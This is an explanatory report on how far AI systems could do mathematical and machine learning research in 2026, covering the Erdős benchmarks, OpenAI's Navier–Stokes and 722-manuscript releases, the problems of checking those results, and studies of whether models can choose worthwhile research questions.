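The other list contains only Erdős problems and does give percentages. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, chose 68 of the 652 that were open in August 2026. He wanted problems whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. Many of the Erdős problems that AI had solved before then were obscure and needed only standard techniques, as in Aletheia's run on 700 of them.

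Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test in which each model gets one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and has to produce a proof or disproof in Lean. It reports that four of the first five models solved nothing. The fifth, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved two problems. Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and different setups.

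| GPT-6 Astra | Under the fixed budget | Across all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved at least once | 2 of 68 (3%) | 5 of 68 (7%) |
| Total cost | About $20,000 | Over $220,000 |
| Cost per solved problem | About $10,000 | Over $44,000 |

Epoch also lists what each successful attempt cost. The cheapest successes on the five problems add up to $1,586. A press release could have truthfully announced that an AI had solved five important open problems for less than $1,600, while leaving out more than 99% of the spending.

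AI can solve more than 3% of these problems. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026), and many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. The Lean requirement may also keep scores down, because a model can find the right argument and then use up its budget while formalizing it. When people formalized an OpenAI model's 18-page solution to another Erdős problem, the result was 1.2 million lines long.

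Bloom admits that his choice of problems reflects his own taste, and seven of the 68 are about Sidon sets. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) avoids this by testing models on a random sample from a collection of human-made conjectures.

The gap in results between First Proof and Epoch's Erdős list shows how much a model's success depends on the problem. A mathematician who gives a model a lemma that she knows has a short proof makes success much more likely, even if she tells it nothing about the proof.

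### What a hint adds

Balko and colleagues record what people contributed to each of the eight results they obtained with Bolzano.

| Field | Result | What people contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity theory | A chain of searches, each depending on the last, can be harder than a single search | The question, then a new strategy for the proof |
| Geometry | A shape whose copies tile the plane in two parts with different repeating patterns | The question |
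| Cryptography | A security proof for checking many polynomials at many points together | A simplified protocol and a proof of an easier case |
| Search trees | A structural property that holds up to a small factor | The question |
| Combinatorics | A conjecture from a 2020 workshop is false | The conjecture |
| Computational complexity | A problem about the spread of culture is hard on general networks but easy on those without loops | The question, with a small error that Bolzano corrected |
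| Game theory | In some games, every approximate equilibrium of a certain type has to mix many outcomes | The question and the direction of the proof |
| Heaps (a way of storing data) | Two guarantees of speed are equivalent | An earlier human proof of the same result |

In four of the eight cases, people contributed only the question or conjecture. In the other four, their hints were often short but important. In complexity theory, the expert told Bolzano to drop its case analysis and instead show that a typical circuit contains "useless" collisions, which don't reveal a solution. In cryptography, the researchers supplied a proof for many polynomials at a single point, and Bolzano extended it to many points in six rounds. Lupsasca had helped GPT-5 Pro in much the same way by giving it an easier equation first.

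Balko and colleagues conclude that in early 2026 human guidance still mattered for choosing problems, for high-level strategy and for verification. Their evidence on strategy is suggestive but not conclusive, because nobody tested whether Bolzano would have changed course by itself if it had continued for four more rounds without the expert's advice. The researchers also selected the eight problems because they had gone well, so they don't show how often Bolzano needs a hint or how often a hint is enough.

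### When the answer has no fixed form

Machine learning researchers often have to decide what evidence would answer their question and when they have enough of it, whereas mathematicians can usually say what would settle theirs. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on two such machine learning questions, both taken from unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The first was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The second was how to design a detector that warns when the data given to a model for tabular data have changed in character.

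For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and separate credit for experiments. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. People intervened in the runs only to fix a bug in the scaffold, extend the deadline by a day, and ask for a more readable draft.

The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. This surprised Kirgis's collaborators. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. The reviewers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but they rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

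The agents gave up on good ideas too early. The one working on the detector tried six approaches, mostly on artificially altered data, and had dropped them all within fourteen hours, with 110 hours left. Instead of looking for another approach, it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector was possible. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed it, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, because a few failed attempts don't show that every attempt would fail. The agent working on personas had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. Both agents left more than half their model budget unspent.

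The agents also had access to good criticism. An AI reviewer raised nearly the same objection as Nguyen, telling the detector agent that failing with six hand-designed statistics did not prove its general claim. Neither agent's paper was good enough for acceptance in any of about fifteen rounds of self-review. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. A supervisor who read the same reviews might have told them to find better data or start again. Ryu made this kind of decision himself whenever he abandoned an approach to Nesterov's method.

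To check that the scaffold wasn't to blame, the team gave the detector question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. The model did find a dataset with real changes in it. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly.

Two questions are too few to estimate how often agents fail at such research. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they disclose this as a possible bias. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report that they had failed, so the instructions may explain some of the weak negative results. More time alone probably would not have helped, though, since the agents didn't use all the time they had.

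### The questions came from people

In all of these tests, someone wrote down the question before the system started work. The tests can therefore show what happens when a model loses an expert's guidance, but not what happens when people also stop choosing the problems. First Proof states that it did not test choosing questions or developing new theories. People had also done some of the work of breaking down the problems for its first ten questions, because recognising which lemmas were crucial steps in the longer papers took "significant effort". Kirgis and colleagues likewise used only one research question from each paper, and each paper's authors worded it for the agent.

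Testing problem selection would be harder, because there is no answer to compare with the model's choice. First Proof's second-batch organisers write that they have no concrete proposal for measuring whether AI can come up with interesting conjectures or useful definitions. Bolzano came a little closer to choosing its own problem than the other systems did. After disproving the conjecture from the 2020 workshop, it proposed a corrected version and proved some bounds for it, but people had still chosen the topic.

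## Who chose the problems in the AI companies' own mathematical results?

A mathematician who brings a question to a model usually has her own reasons for asking it, but a company that runs its own model on open problems may have other reasons, such as finding out how good the model is. OpenAI made several large mathematical announcements in 2026, and four of them show how a company can get its problems from different sources. The first problem came from a test set, the most famous one from a rumour about rivals, and those in a batch of 722 manuscripts from a list of about 4,000 questions. OpenAI is also the main source on how its model reached these results, so outsiders know only about the failures it has disclosed.

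### A conjecture in a test set

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. In a square grid with spacing 1, almost every point has four neighbours at distance 1, which makes about 2n pairs. A grid with spacing 1/5 has about 6n pairs, because almost every point has twelve others five spacings away (four along the grid lines and eight at an angle, since 3² + 4² = 5²). Other spacings give even more pairs, but the number of pairs per point still grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of n. Erdős conjectured that this holds for every arrangement of points.

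An unreleased OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026. For infinitely many values of n, it constructed sets of n points with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, for some fixed δ > 0. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, showed that δ can be 0.014. The factor n^0.014 is only about 1.2 for a million points, but it grows with n, and the new sets eventually have more pairs than any shrunken grid. The older construction uses the Gaussian integers, which are the numbers a + bi where a and b are whole and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with number systems that have richer symmetries, which produce more differences of length 1. Number theorists already knew these systems but had not expected them to matter for a question about distances in the plane.

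According to OpenAI (2026), the model was general-purpose, and nobody had trained it specifically for mathematics or aimed it at this problem. Staff ran it on a collection of Erdős problems to test whether advanced models could contribute to research. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it. The later Lean version was far longer than the written proof, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the written proof could cite, as Epoch AI explains.

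OpenAI doesn't say how many problems were in the collection, how many the model failed to solve, or how long the successful run took. It later measured how often its models succeeded with different amounts of computing power, but only on this one problem.

Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026) reports that the mathematician Daniel Litt called the model's proof on the unit distance problem the first result "produced autonomously by an AI" that he found exciting in itself. OpenAI also calls the proof autonomous, yet ends its announcement by saying that "people choose the problems that matter". In this case, people had chosen a collection of problems and singled out the unit distance problem only after the model had solved it.

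### Ten results for $2,000

On 1 August, OpenAI announced ten more results, this time by an internal version of its next major model, Astra. They include better limits on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space and a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns whether certain algebraic structures determine the groups they come from. Erdős posed three of the problems the model solved.

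Ehrhart's volume conjecture is one of the easier results to picture. It concerns convex shapes whose only interior grid point is their centre of mass. In the plane, such a shape has an area of at most 4.5. The triangle with corners (−1, −1), (2, −1) and (−1, 2) has exactly this area, and its centre of mass is (0, 0). OpenAI's proof gives the largest possible volume in every dimension.

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says the company tests its models on open research problems during development and was sharing a selection of the results. It doesn't say who chose those problems or how many others the model tried. People turned the model's arguments into manuscripts with the model's help, and the model also wrote each proof in Lean. The company takes responsibility for their correctness. Quartz (2026) reports that the Lean files contain no "sorry", the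 word that marks a step that still needs a proof.

OpenAI also wrote that the total number of tokens behind the solutions to "these problems" would have cost about $2,000 at the prices of its Sol model. Its wording supports reading this as the total for all ten problems, or about $200 each, which is how Science Media Centre España's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems* interprets it. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a blog post with the same title as OpenAI's page, took it to mean just under $2,000 for each problem.

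On either reading, the price covers only the tokens needed to find the solutions. It leaves out the time people spent on the manuscripts, and Willison points out that OpenAI didn't say how often it had spent such a sum without finding a solution. In Epoch's test of a pre-release Astra, all the attempts together cost about 139 times as much as the cheapest successes. If the same ratio applied to OpenAI's ten results, $2,000 would become roughly $280,000. OpenAI's problems and methods were different, so the true ratio could be much lower or higher.

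### Why OpenAI took up Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, one of which is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must always stay smooth. If not, it could develop a singularity, where its speed grows without limit within a finite time. Clay accepts a proof of any one of four statements. In A and B, the flow always stays smooth, while in C and D it can break down, possibly with an outside force pushing the fluid.

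OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of C and D on 8 September. In the proof, a smooth force acting on a fluid at rest creates a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches long and thin. Its core spins ever faster as it shrinks, yet the total energy stays finite. The hard part is making the enormous terms in the equations cancel precisely enough to keep the force smooth.

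OpenAI says it took up the Navier-Stokes problem after its researchers heard rumours on 1 September that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They decided to try a new internal model, which had been in training since 28 August, on all of the open Millennium problems and a few other important problems. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

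Staff assigned versions A and B of the Navier–Stokes problem to some groups of agents and C and D to others. They also gave the system easier problems, including a similar question about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity (internal friction). Nearly 100 agents worked on that question for about 50 hours and found a singularity that needs no outside force. Navier–Stokes then looked like the most promising target, so staff moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution.

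Staff also encouraged the groups to try different approaches. They later used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. When a better-trained version of the model became available during the run, staff switched the agents to it. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and found its proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then needed another 17 hours to write and check the Lean version.

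The agents produced about 300 billion tokens across all the problems, including about 130 billion on Navier–Stokes. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost of solving Navier–Stokes in the "millions of dollars". OpenAI announced no solutions to the other five Millennium problems. It gave better information about failures here than in May or August, but this doesn't show that the model was unable to solve those five, because staff had taken agents off them partway through.

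As in Lupsasca's session with GPT-5 Pro, people decided to move from an easier, solved problem to the harder one. Unlike Lupsasca, OpenAI's staff did not already know the answer to the harder problem.

### Buckmaster, Alpöge and the rumour

About twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had announced solutions to several closely related problems, including the Euler equations with a smooth outside force. He had worked on them for nearly a year with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, using Claude and Codex. OpenAI later realised that the rumour it had heard was about them. After completing its own proof, OpenAI contacted the pair to offer a simultaneous release, and only then learned that the rumour was wrong and they had not solved a Millennium problem.

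The pair had built on a strategy of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that the strategy is to stack infinitely many "layers", each a well-behaved flow with a smooth force, so that the combined flow has a singularity. However, the combined force was no longer smooth. Both AI projects appear to have overcome this obstacle, and Quanta reports that both relied heavily on the earlier work. Charles Fefferman, who wrote Clay's official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

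Buckmaster said that OpenAI started its effort only after receiving information about his work with Alpöge. The pair had kept drafts in Codex, and he asked whether OpenAI's model had trained on them or had access to them. According to his statement, he was told that the model did not look up user data, but got no answer when he asked again about training. He wrote that he was making no accusation, although Quanta thought he seemed to suggest that OpenAI might have benefited from the drafts.

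OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen any of the pair's work before its release, and said no one had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. In September it added that it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that OpenAI has since said an internal investigation confirmed that Buckmaster's prompts "could not have influenced the system in any way, including through training".

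The public evidence doesn't settle this. OpenAI points out that only Buckmaster and Alpöge's Euler result involves a force, and that the two proofs differ significantly. These differences make direct copying less likely, but outsiders would need to see the training data to judge whether the drafts had any subtler influence. OpenAI acknowledges the pair's priority on the Euler equations with a force.

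No one disputes that a rumour prompted OpenAI's effort. In a comment that Willison (2026) quotes, Terence Tao warned that even a rumour can now "trigger a massive amount of AI-powered effort" on a problem someone else is studying. He feared that mathematicians would stop sharing promising ideas. Rumours could also draw researchers into a race before language models existed, but a rival group of people would have needed far longer than four days to catch up.

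### What Lean confirmed about Navier–Stokes

Going into December 2026, mathematicians had good reason to believe OpenAI's theorem but less reason to trust the paper that explains it. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compares the paper with the Lean code and finds that they don't match. In one lemma, for example, the paper claims a stronger estimate than the code proves. The code therefore doesn't guarantee that the paper's argument is correct.

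Anders Hansen of Cambridge, whose team published this finding in October, doubts that the problem is fatal. He thinks the Lean code contains a solution to Navier–Stokes, but not the one in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two different proofs. If so, mathematicians who read the paper to learn why the fluid breaks down have been studying an argument that Lean has not checked.

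Clay said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried". Its rules require a solution to have been in print for at least two years and to have won general acceptance. OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the prize.

In a 79-page paper posted on 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge argue that a singularity can form without any outside force. Clay's rules allow the force used in OpenAI's proof, but many mathematicians had cared most about the version without one. A key step in the new paper depends on a file of numerical data that the pair had not yet released in late November, so nobody else could fully check the paper.

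### 4,000 questions and 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, grouped into 372 families of related results. They include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, an important open question about the limits of efficient computation, and a claimed proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The second result would follow immediately from the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2. Alpöge announced a proof of the hypothesis in November.

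OpenAI's 722 manuscripts came from another test. The company had expanded its evaluations because its existing mathematics benchmarks had become too easy for its models, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company posed roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough.

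It isn't clear who wrote all of these questions. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians suspected the model, rather than anyone at OpenAI, had posed some of the problems, because they were so specialised or went against what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer when Scientific American asked about this, and it did not publish its prompts.

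The questions that went against expert opinion may have a simpler explanation. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI asked some agents to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down. If it did the same with its 4,000 problems, it would have asked for many proofs that no expert expected to exist. Asking for proofs of both answers would not explain the very specialised questions.

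Most results came from one fixed procedure, which used about as much computing power per result as ChatGPT Pro uses in three hours of thinking. The exceptions include the result on the zeta function, where people edited the write-up to make it more readable, and a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture.

The model's success rate may differ from the 9% obtained by dividing 372 families by about 4,000 problems, because a family can contain several results and OpenAI left out results that it considered less significant. The figure of three hours per result could also be misleading. If the model had spent three hours on each of the 4,000 problems, the total would be 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours per published family. OpenAI's release is still more informative than the announcements in May and August because it includes statistics on the number of attempts.

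Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve as well as the ones it solved. The company says there are thousands of failures. The list would help mathematicians judge which kinds of questions are worth giving to a model. It might also show that the successes cluster in a few fields, or that the model mostly solved problems few people had tried.

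### Who checks the manuscripts?

All ten of the August results came with Lean proofs. In October, only about 42% of the main results had one, according to the repository. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that a company representative told Retraction Watch that about half of the results were released without full verification. The two figures may count different things. Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of the proofs that Lean hasn't checked will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

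OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after their release because of a sign error in one of them. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised fourteen others to repair proofs, correct statements and clarify assumptions. In a single day, it withdrew or revised about 2.4% of the collection. OpenAI said it had found the problems in an internal audit, but later press reports credited outside experts with spotting the sign error. At the end of November, Infobae still counted three withdrawals. The number of errors could be much higher, because few people had read most of the manuscripts closely. OpenAI publishes each correction as a new version and keeps the old one available.

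Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the abstracts overwhelming to go through, as they fill a guide of about 40 pages. The quality of the writing also varies. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the papers if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, thought the ones he looked at cited other researchers better than earlier AI papers had.

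If 58% of the 372 families have no Lean proof for their main result, about 216 families lack one. Studying each of these closely for ten hours, as in the Aletheia example, would take roughly 2,160 hours, more than a year of full-time work. No one person could do it, because the manuscripts cover so many fields.

Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thinks OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts with Lean proofs first. That would have left more of the checking to the company, which could probably have handled it, since Astra formalized the Navier–Stokes proof in 17 hours. OpenAI says it will keep adding Lean proofs and will fund workshops and conferences to help mathematicians understand the results. It consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians before the release, but International Business Times reports that the group has not endorsed the findings.

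OpenAI announced solutions to three more long-standing problems on 26 October, and it took almost the opposite approach with one of them, withholding the proof while five outside physicists assessed it. That result concerns the mathematical foundations of Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the five physicists declared themselves satisfied on 10 November and published about a million lines of Lean. They had checked that the formal statement matched the problem, but said of the 1,147-page written proof that "we do not claim to fully understand" it. The written proof remained secret, which spared other mathematicians a large amount of unchecked text but also kept them from studying the argument.

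### How autonomous were these results?

| Announcement | Where the problem came from | What people did during or after the run |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance (May) | A test set of Erdős problems | Outside mathematicians checked and explained the proof |
| Ten results (August) | Known open problems; OpenAI selected which results to publish | Staff prepared the manuscripts with the model |
| Navier–Stokes (September) | Clay's list, after a rumour about rivals | Staff moved agents between problems and passed ideas between groups |
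| 722 manuscripts (October) | About 4,000 questions of partly unclear origin | Staff selected results, edited at least one write-up and corrected errors |

The unit distance proof comes closest to being strictly autonomous, with no mathematical help from people. The ten August results may qualify too, but OpenAI doesn't describe the prompts, so readers have to rely on its statement that the system generated the arguments. Most of the October results came from a fixed procedure, which gave people little opportunity to provide hints on individual problems.

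The Navier–Stokes result is harder to classify. By OpenAI's account, the mathematical ideas in the follow-up prompts came from the agents. But staff decided to try easier problems first, recognised how the Euler solution could be used, and arranged the exchange of ideas between groups. In the 2025 collaborations, researchers such as Ryu steered the work in this way. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that the paper acknowledges mathematicians and AI models working together. Collaboration seems a fairer description than "autonomous", even though the agents did nearly all the mathematics.

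Even where the word fits, it describes only how the model found the proof. In May and October, OpenAI wanted to measure its models, and nobody there had to care about any particular problem until the model had solved it. In September, staff chose their targets because they thought someone else had solved two of them. OpenAI does not report in any of these cases that the model decided what was worth studying.

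Alpöge's account of his work on the Riemann hypothesis describes a more traditional research project. He chose the approach and steered Claude towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. He said Claude then "far outpaced me" and supplied key steps, some of which he could not yet fully explain. Claude may have contributed as much to that proof as OpenAI's agents did to theirs, but Alpöge chose the direction of the work for a mathematical reason.

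The specialised questions in the October release could be an exception. If the model wrote them, it did part of the problem selection, although people still set up the evaluation and decided which answers to publish. An outsider could test this by comparing the 4,000 prompts with existing lists of open problems, but OpenAI would have to release the prompts first.

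## Can AI systems choose worthwhile research problems?

OpenAI's model may have written some of the 4,000 questions in its October evaluation, but writing questions is only part of choosing what to work on. A researcher also has to predict which questions she can answer, judge which answers would matter, and revise her agenda as results come in, as our imagined mathematician did when her constructions kept failing.

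Models can easily list research questions. They can also predict the results of small machine learning experiments better than chance, and do so more accurately when given the results of earlier experiments. It is much less certain that they can identify important questions, because researchers have had to test this with indirect measures such as reviewers' ratings and citation counts.

### Listing questions

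*A Human-AI Collaborative Workflow for Mathematical Discovery* (Li, Lai and colleagues, 2025) describes a project that began with a vague plan to combine quantum algorithms with optimization on manifolds (curved spaces). A language model gave the researchers a list of possible directions, with the background each would need and some notes on feasibility. They used the list as a rough guide and dropped ideas that were ill-posed or unlikely to lead to a clean analysis. After several rounds, they settled on Grover's algorithm, a quantum method for searching an unsorted list.

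Li and colleagues also ask models to vary known theorems systematically, for example by weakening an assumption or asking whether the converse holds. This can produce almost any number of questions. They write that the main difficulty is selecting the ones that are important, feasible and worth developing, and that this still depends on expert judgment.

### Predicting which ideas will work

In mathematics, the simplest way to find out whether a model can solve a problem is often to let it try, as Feng's team did with 700 Erdős problems. Machine learning experiments can take days of expensive computing, so predicting their results well saves more time and money. These predictions are also narrower, since they concern how much a proposed change will improve a score rather than whether anyone can solve an open problem.

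In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had three language models propose 288 changes to programs for past data science competitions on tasks such as predicting taxi fares. One change added a second prediction model to a program and averaged the two models' predictions, which reduced the error from 0.432 to 0.361. Five language models then predicted the score after each change, given the idea, the code change, and the current code and score.

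Claude Opus 5.5 made the best predictions of the five models. It got the direction of the change right for 82% of the ideas, and its predictions explained about half of the variation in the results (R² = 0.49). GPT-6 Astra got the direction right for 76% of the ideas (R² = 0.38), and Kimi K3, the weakest, for 69% (R² = 0.13).

Bansal and colleagues use R² to estimate how useful a model would be for picking one idea out of many. Suppose predicted and actual gains both follow bell curves, with correlation r = √R². If an idea's predicted gain is z standard deviations above average, its actual gain will on average be r × z standard deviations above average. In any large batch, the highest predicted gain and the highest actual gain are about the same number of standard deviations above their own averages. Choosing the idea with the highest prediction therefore achieves, on average, a fraction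 r of the best available gain, measured from the average idea. For Opus 5.5, r is √0.49 = 0.7, so the idea it rates highest would achieve about 70% of that gain. The figure is 36% for Kimi K3 and zero for a random choice.

The results behind these averages varied widely by task. The R² for Opus 5.5 was 0.94 on recognising toxic comments but 0.39 on identifying dog breeds. Every model also underestimated large changes, the ones researchers would most like to find. The test may also have been easier than real research, because half of the prompts asked for ideas that would make the score worse. Distinguishing those ideas from serious attempts at improvement is probably easier than ranking several serious attempts.

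Researchers can also train models to predict which research ideas will succeed. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) uses 11,488 pairs of ideas from 724 benchmark leaderboards. The model reads a research goal and two ideas and predicts which idea scored higher, and the leaderboard provides the correct answer.

### Ratings before and after the work

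A good leaderboard score doesn't make an idea worth pursuing. Researchers often ask experts to rate ideas instead, and an earlier study found that experts rated an AI agent's ideas as more novel than those of other experts. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested whether the ideas would keep those ratings after someone carried out the research.

In one study, 43 researchers in natural language processing each carried out a research idea randomly assigned to them from a topic they had chosen. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24 of the ideas and human experts had written the other 19, but the researchers didn't know which were which. They spent an average of 103 hours on their projects, and each wrote a short paper about the work. They could change details of the experiments, such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Then 58 reviewers, who also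 didn't know where the ideas came from, scored the finished projects from 1 to 10.

| Average score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The AI ideas also finished with lower scores, but 43 projects are too few to establish that they were worse. If each of the 181 reviews is counted separately, the human ideas score significantly higher on everything except novelty. However, four or five reviewers read each project, so the reviews aren't all independent.

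Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so current models might show a smaller drop. But the study also raises doubts about the ratings themselves, because in most cases an idea's score before the work was only weakly related to its score afterwards. Among the AI ideas, the proposals that had excited reviewers most even tended to become less exciting projects. Judging ideas only on paper may therefore reward those that are well described.

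### Learning from citations

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citations to measure how much a paper matters. They trained models to read the titles and abstracts of two papers from the same field and period and predict which had more citations. The full dataset contains 720,341 such pairs. In one example, a model compared a paper on a new training algorithm with one on a method for generating training data. It correctly predicted that the algorithm paper had more citations, and its stated reason was that such methods stay useful longer.

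The best of these models, Scientific Judge, was right on 82.7% of the test pairs, up from 69.7% before training and compared with 81.6% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. An answer counted as correct only if the model picked the right paper whichever one was shown first, so guessing would score about 25%. Scientific Judge did just as well on papers from 2025, which it could not have seen in this training. Training also helped when the two papers were on similar topics or linked to the same professor, so the models had learned more than which subjects are fashionable and which authors are famous.

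Tong and colleagues then trained a second model, Scientific Thinker, to propose follow-up ideas that a smaller version of Scientific Judge would prefer. Three other language models compared its ideas with those of its untrained version and chose the trained model's 81.5% of the time. But only models judged the ideas, and nobody carried any of them out. Given what happened to the AI ideas in Si's study, a high score at this stage is weak evidence that the ideas are worthwhile.

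Citations are an imperfect measure of value because, as Tong and colleagues acknowledge, some important papers receive few at first. They also trained on pairs in which one paper had significantly more citations than the other, but researchers often have to choose between several ideas that all look reasonable. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that models reviewing papers put too much weight on technical validity and too little on novelty, compared with experts.

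Some of the most important choices in mathematics involve inventing concepts that people then use to state new problems. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* draws on interviews in July 2026 with more than 20 mathematicians, several of whom doubted that AI would be good at inventing such concepts. Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal and was about to join OpenAI's safety team, was sceptical of such limits. He pointed out that people had once said AI would never do mathematics at all, and later that it would never get beyond contest problems.

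### Changing the plan as results arrive

In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model learns from earlier experiments when it chooses the next ones. They collected records of 2,653 experiments from nine settings, most of which involved training small language models. Claude Opus 5 then ranked new experiments by how much it expected each to help, with or without the earlier records.

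They compared its rankings with the actual results using a rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. Records from the same setting raised the average correlation from 0.51 to 0.77. In a separate test, records from other settings raised it from 0.63 to 0.73. Records also helped more than extra reasoning did. In one setting, going from low to maximum reasoning effort raised the correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at low effort raised it to 0.89.

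Past results can also mislead. A simple statistical method that looked up similar experiments predicted that a change to the training algorithm would help in a setting called Nanochat, because such changes had mostly helped elsewhere. But Nanochat already used that family of algorithms, and the change made the results worse. Opus 5 had predicted the loss almost exactly without any records of past experiments.

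Wang and colleagues also had models choose 24 experiments over several rounds. Starting with records from the same setting improved the best result by 15.8%, and starting with records from other settings improved it by 11.6%. The models could revise their choice of experiments, but the goal of making a small language model predict text better was fixed, so they never had to judge whether a different goal would be more worthwhile. In Kirgis's study, where agents had more freedom to decide what would answer the question, they gave up on good ideas too early.

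### Setting goals with the AI co-mathematician

In Google's AI co-mathematician, the user and the software both help set the goals. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the moving sofa problem, the problem of finding the largest flat shape that can be moved around a right-angled corner. The user uploads a paper and says they want to prove upper bounds for some variants. A coordinator agent reads the paper, replies that two of the variants are still open, and asks which one the user wants to study and whether any new bound would be enough.

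The coordinator then drafts a research question and a list of goals. The user reads the list, asks for changes to the wording and formally approves it. The coordinator assigns the goals to other agents only after this approval, and those agents choose their own methods. In the example, one searches the literature, another designs a computer search, and a third runs it. If the search is too slow, the coordinator reports this and asks the user for a better idea. The user can also add a new line of work or redirect an existing one at any time.

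Marc Lackenby, a mathematician who tested the system, used it to answer a question about finite groups from the Kourovka Notebook, a well-known list of problems in group theory. Some agents tried to prove the statement and others tried to disprove it. The agents looking for a counterexample found two suggestive examples, concluded that these didn't settle the question, and were about to stop with a sharper conjecture. An AI reviewer then found a way to prove the original statement, so they changed direction. A reviewer pointed out a gap in the resulting proof, and Lackenby knew how to fill it.

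The agents therefore made an important change to their plan, but they were still working on the question Lackenby had typed in. Another user, Gergely Bérczi, gave the system several conjectures about the coefficients of certain polynomials. It found that one conjecture was false in the two smallest cases and corrected the statement before looking for a proof. Semon Rezchikov found the system useful for deciding when to abandon an approach. He said he could easily have spent a week on one that it helped him rule out quickly.

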